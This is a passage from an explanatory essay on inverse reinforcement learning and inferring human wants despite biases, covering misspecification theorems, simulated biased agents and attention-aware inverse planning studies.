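In the cases so far, the person being observed has not tried to help the observer. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), asked people to cross a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Some colours were safe, and stepping on a tile of any other colour lost them 2 points. One group only did the task, while the other also had to show an observer which colours were safe. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm estimated the rewards better from the second group's paths. Someone who only wants to reach the goal reveals little about the tiles off their route, but a teacher can take a detour to show that a colour is safe.

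Ho, Cushman and colleagues write in later work that such demonstrations depend on a shared understanding that the actor also means to convey something. To take full advantage of them, an observer has to know when someone is teaching and assume that the teacher is sincere and knows what they want. The same is true of praise and criticism. In one study that Ho and Griffiths describe, people gave a beginner a high reward for a moderately good move, but gave an expert a low or even negative reward for the same move. A machine that treated those rewards as measurements of the move's quality would badly misjudge it.

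A liar who wanted the opposite could give the same demonstration. Assuming the teacher is sincere rules out the liar, but this is a normative assumption, though an easy one to accept in most lessons. It helps less with the person who took the $45. If they don't know whether they were being prudent or timid, they can't teach a machine the answer.

### Whose judgement?

People easily rule out the money-hater, but they are less reliable at choosing between two sensible accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People within one culture disagree too, as they did about which gambles were rational. A person's judgements of their own values can even change with the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude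 that any account of someone's wants and mistakes also contains information about whoever drew it up, such as their culture and how they came to the question.

None of this evidence suggests that any culture accepts the degenerate pairs. The disagreements concern finer questions, but those include the $45 choice and the diner's lunch.

A better model of the observers would not settle such questions. Ho and Griffiths describe neural networks, tested in 2018, that could not properly distinguish what is true from what someone believes, and they infer that a learner probably needs some built-in structure about rational action. That evidence predates today's language models, which learn from text full of people explaining one another's behaviour and might match human judgements much more closely. But suppose a model correctly predicted that 70% of observers would say the person who took the $45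 had lost their nerve. The prediction would be about the observers, and a machine that takes the gamble on the person's behalf must also assume that they are right, or at least that it should act as if they were. Researchers who set the goal in a laboratory maze can check observers' answers against it, but nobody can do that for the $45. Evans and colleagues themselves call for alternatives to human inferences as the standard for judging algorithms.

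The best reply is that we have nowhere to start except people's judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner–reward pair "reasonable" if it is compatible with human judgements about rationality. Without such judgements, they would have no grounds for calling the other pairs absurd. Anyone who refuses to trust these judgements at all can't say what a correct answer would look like. The reply also requires only one short normative assumption, that people's judgements of what someone wants are good evidence of what that person wants. Psychologists can fill in most of the detail by experiment.

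The theorem's main point still holds under this reply, because the sentence is a premise that behaviour did not supply. The reply also shows only that an account of wants must start from human judgements, not that it should treat them as final. A machine that copies observers will also copy any mistake they share. When observers disagree, someone has to decide whose judgement counts. In the $45 example, the obvious candidate is the person who made the choice, but their answer may depend on what they were asked just before.

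## How accurate must a model of human decisions be?

Suppose we grant the assumptions that cognitive scientists need, such as that participants want the payoffs and use their minds well. A machine could then take its planner from cognitive science and infer what a person wants. The planner would still be wrong in places, because no model captures everything about how people decide. This mismatch between the planner a machine assumes and the one the person has is called *misspecification*. Better psychology will steadily produce better inferences if small mismatches cause only small mistakes about what people want, but even a very good model may be unsafe to rely on if they can cause large ones.

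Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mismatches are harmless. In their framework, the person has a reward function R* and a planner g, so the machine observes the policy g(R*). The machine assumes a planner f and settles on some reward function R_H that would explain what it saw:

f(R_H) = g(R*)

The question is how far R_H can be from R*.

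### What a correct planner leaves open

Even if the machine has the right planner, several reward functions can produce the same policy. How much this matters depends on the planner. If people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose optimally apart from random slips and make worse slips less often, the machine can infer from their policy how they would rank every possible policy. If people never slip, it can infer which policies are best for them, but usually not how the others compare.

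This is good news only if the machine acts in the environment where it watched the person. Suppose it has worked out that a 50% chance of $100 is worth 0.50 to someone. They may value winning at 1 and losing at 0, or winning at 0 and losing at 1, since both average 0.50. The difference doesn't affect any choice about this gamble. But if the chance of winning rises to 60%, the gamble is worth 0.60 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in how actions lead to outcomes, however slight, reward functions that the machine could not tell apart may disagree as much as any two reward functions can. Here too, watching the person in several environments helps.

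### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
3. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
4. f and g are different planners.

The first condition matters most because it guarantees that the reward function the machine infers is equivalent to the true one. The second ensures that the machine never observes behaviour that its planner makes impossible, and the third excludes planners that would fail even without a mismatch. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they rank all policies alike or, less strictly, if they have the same optimal policies.

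One of their theorems uses the less strict meaning. Fix the environment, and let Π⁺ be the set of policies that give every action some chance in every situation. Let F be the set of planners that always produce policies in Π⁺ and whose most probable actions, in every situation, are exactly the optimal ones. Take any f in F that can produce every policy in Π⁺. Then, for every other planner g,

f is robust to misspecification with g ⟺ g ∈ F

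A machine that allows for random slips will correctly learn what is best for people if their most likely choice is always the best one, but this is not guaranteed if a worse choice is sometimes the most likely. The theorem covers the most common way of allowing for slips, the Boltzmann-rational planner, because that planner satisfies the conditions on f.

Suppose someone wants only money, so that $45 is worth 0.45 to them and the gamble 0.50. The machine assumes a softmax rule with a reliability of 20, under which this person would take the gamble 73% of the time. If they are more careless and take it 60% of the time, the machine infers that the gamble is better by ln(0.6/0.4)/20, or about 0.02. This is less than the true difference of 0.05, but the machine still correctly chooses the gamble for them. If a bias towards certainty means they take the gamble only 40% of the time, the machine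 infers that the $45 is better by 0.02 and wrongly chooses it for them.

The machine would have chosen correctly at 51% and wrongly at 49%. So no general level of predictive accuracy makes a planner safe. Its safety depends on whether its errors change which option looks best, as systematic biases do.

A machine that needs a person's full ranking of policies can tolerate much less error in its model of their decisions. The Boltzmann-rational planner is then robust only to a wrong estimate of how reliably people choose. A planner that assumes people always choose perfectly is not robust to any misspecification, by either standard.

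### When a small error becomes a large one

An inferred reward function might be slightly wrong but still useful, so Skalse and Abate also measure the distance between reward functions. On their scale, the distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 if they are opposites. A small distance guarantees that acting on one reward function leads to little regret as measured by the other.

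Even by this measure, some tiny errors in the planner can be disastrous. Most planners multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount γ is a number just below 1. If the machine has γ even slightly wrong, no guarantee can keep the error below 0.5, which is already very large. The reason is a change to the reward function called potential shaping. Give every situation s any number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path the additions cancel, except for a fixed amount at the start, so the person's behaviour stays the same. A machine that assumes γ = 0.99 therefore can't tell whether such a term is present. But suppose the person's discount is really 0.98:

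0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is harmless for this person, but the last term is a real bonus for reaching s′. If Φ(s′) is 1,000, the bonus is 10, which could outweigh everything they care about. Mistakes about how actions lead to outcomes can do similar damage.

Skalse and Abate also prove that if small changes in what people want cause only small changes in what they do, an arbitrarily small error in the predicted policy can produce almost the largest possible error in the inferred reward. But the proof depends on people who are almost indifferent between their options. For example, someone who very slightly prefers tea to coffee might choose tea 50.5% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference might choose it 49.5% of the time. Skalse and Abate concede that such reward functions are unlikely, so this theorem is a weaker reason for worry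 than the one about discounts.

All these results concern the worst case, and a learner that favours modest reward functions would rarely wrongly infer a bonus of 1,000. Skalse and Abate report that most of their analysis still holds when they restrict which reward functions people can have or learners can infer. They conclude that engineers should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and check what it infers.

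More realistic planners can introduce new ambiguities. People seem to discount hyperbolically, as in the earlier example of $100 today against $110 tomorrow. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person who can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). This person divides rewards one step away by 2 and rewards two steps away by 3. At first the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so they buy the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home instead.

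It is unclear whether this person's best policy is to exercise or to go home, and researchers have to choose an answer before they can define the planner. Skalse and Abate prove that, even with the right planner, the behaviour of people who discount this way generally doesn't reveal which policy is best for them.

### Tests on simulated people

Nobody has an independent record of what a real person wants, so researchers have mostly tested these worries on simulated people whose reward function and bias are known.

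Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a machine could learn the planner from data. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they added the assumption that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the machine knows what the person wants in some tasks, or that the person is close to optimal.

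They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged risks and some gave in to temptation, and half also made random slips. A neural network learned the planner from 8,000 examples. In one version, it was given the rewards for 7,000 of them. The machine then acted on the rewards it had inferred. The table gives the share of the maximum reward the machine earned, both on average and for a "naive" person, who doesn't foresee temptation. It also shows how often the machine predicted the naive person's moves on new grids.

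| How the machine got its planner | Reward earned, average | Reward earned, naive person | Moves predicted, naive person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choice | 67.0% | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| Assumed random slips only | 79.7% | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Learned it, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Learned it with no such starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 71.1% |

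The machine in the last row served the naive person worst, even though it predicted that person's moves best. It had learned the planner and the rewards together, without assuming that people are close to optimal, and it failed roughly as one would expect from the theorem.

Learning the planner worked better than assuming a wrong one, but the network planned inaccurately. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% and 86.2% for the main versions of the learned planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that engineers would need a compromise between learning biases from scratch and building in known ones. The exact algorithm also earned 96.1% with the naive person, even though it made no allowance for temptation. With someone who was unbiased but made random slips, it earned only 8.7%. Many biases did little harm in these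 grids because a machine that knows where someone ends up can often ignore how they got there.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared how much harm different mistakes about the planner do. They simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect choice, including optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion, in 20 random environments. The machine had to infer which of 64 reward functions the person had. When it modelled a biased person as someone who makes only random mistakes, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. It often did much better when its model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength.

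They also found that a biased person's goals can be easier to infer than an unbiased person's. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they wanted. Those who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. A machine that knew how far ahead the driver planned gave the true reward function a typical probability of 25% for the seven-step drivers, no better than guessing, and 50% for the three-step drivers.

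Chan and colleagues' result is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorems. The two are compatible because Chan and colleagues measured average performance over a short list of possible wants, none of which gave an enormous bonus for standing in a particular place. An approximate planner may be good enough if the machine already has a sensible idea of what people might want. That idea is a normative assumption, and in these experiments the researchers supplied it by writing the list.

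### Inferring what people overlook

The most direct continuation of Ho and Griffiths's survey is a paper that Ho wrote with other colleagues. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, start from *value-guided construal*, a theory that Ho, Griffiths and others published in 2022. According to this theory, people plan using a simplified picture of their situation, or construal, which leaves out whatever isn't worth thinking about. A driver overtaking on a motorway attends to the car in front and the one in the next lane, and ignores a car parked on the verge. The value of a construal C in situation s is

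VOR(s, C) = V(s, π_C) − |C|

Here π_C is the best policy for the simplified picture, V is what that policy would actually achieve in the real situation, and |C| is the number of objects in the picture. Each object costs one point to keep in mind. Banerjee and colleagues add a bias, H, for habits of attention such as a southern Californian's tendency to overlook ice:

P(C | s) ∝ exp{VOR(s, C) + H(s, C)}

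They tested whether a machine could recover such biases in a grid driving task. Drivers earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone and lost 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carried no penalty but could make the car slip sideways. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases about ice, cones and parked cars, and gave the machine 125 trips by each. It recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but was less accurate about parked cars.

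The formula explains the difference. If noticing a parked car turns a crash into a safe arrival, it gains the driver about 200 points, minus one for the noticing itself. A driver with a 50-point bias against noticing parked cars will still notice this one, as will a driver with a 50-point bias in favour, so their trips look the same. The biases with the worst potential consequences can therefore be the hardest to detect.

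Banerjee and colleagues then looked for a scenario in which standard inverse reinforcement learning would fail. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice, then fitted a model that assumed full attention but could add a reward for driving on ice and adjust the discount and the amount of random error. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often. The driver in the fitted model mostly crossed only the first, drove more erratically and sometimes missed the goal.

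Behaviour can sometimes distinguish a driver who doesn't notice ice from one who likes it, but only if the researchers limit the preferences they consider. The fitted model could reward ice in only two ways. Skalse and Abate point out that a Boltzmann-rational planner can produce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. If the reward function could have assigned any number to any move, it could therefore have matched the driver's choice probabilities in each position.

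Banerjee and colleagues ran a more realistic test using ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. They simulated 215 drivers who each attended to one other vehicle at a time, with biases that depended on how the vehicles were moving. The machine reliably recovered the biases from 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving.

The other vehicles followed paths recorded in real traffic, but the drivers under study were synthetic. The machine was given their reward function and the exact form of their planner. Banerjee and colleagues therefore show how to infer biases from behaviour when the wants are already known, whereas a machine that is to help someone must infer the wants. They leave inferring both together, and testing on human drivers, to future work.

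### Inferring wants and limits from human data

Engineers already infer wants from human behaviour on a large scale by fixing the planner in advance. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model of travellers' route preferences that Google researchers fitted to 110 million trips. The model improved route quality by 16–24%. Economists use similar methods to predict how people would respond to a new tax. But both fields usually assume people maximise their expected reward.

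In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) infer a reward function and part of the planner from human behaviour. In one task, 52 people guided a figure across a road within 30 seconds. In the other, which used existing data, 47 people overtook cars on a simulated motorway. The model assumes that people plan different distances ahead in different situations but want the same things throughout. For the crossing task, it allowed planning depths of 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps.

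On maps and traffic scenarios held back for testing, it predicted 64.7% of actions in the crossing task, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. In the motorway task, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Measures derived from the inferred planning depths also correlated with people's anxiety and impulsivity scores.

The machine first learns the reward function, giving every planning depth equal weight, and then works out how far ahead people look in each situation. Kim and colleagues found that this imitated people better than learning both at once. The correlations with questionnaires are evidence from outside the task that the planning depths reflect something real about the participants, but they don't support the reward function in the same way. As with the money-hater, reversing both the reward function and the planners would leave the predictions and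 the correlations unchanged.
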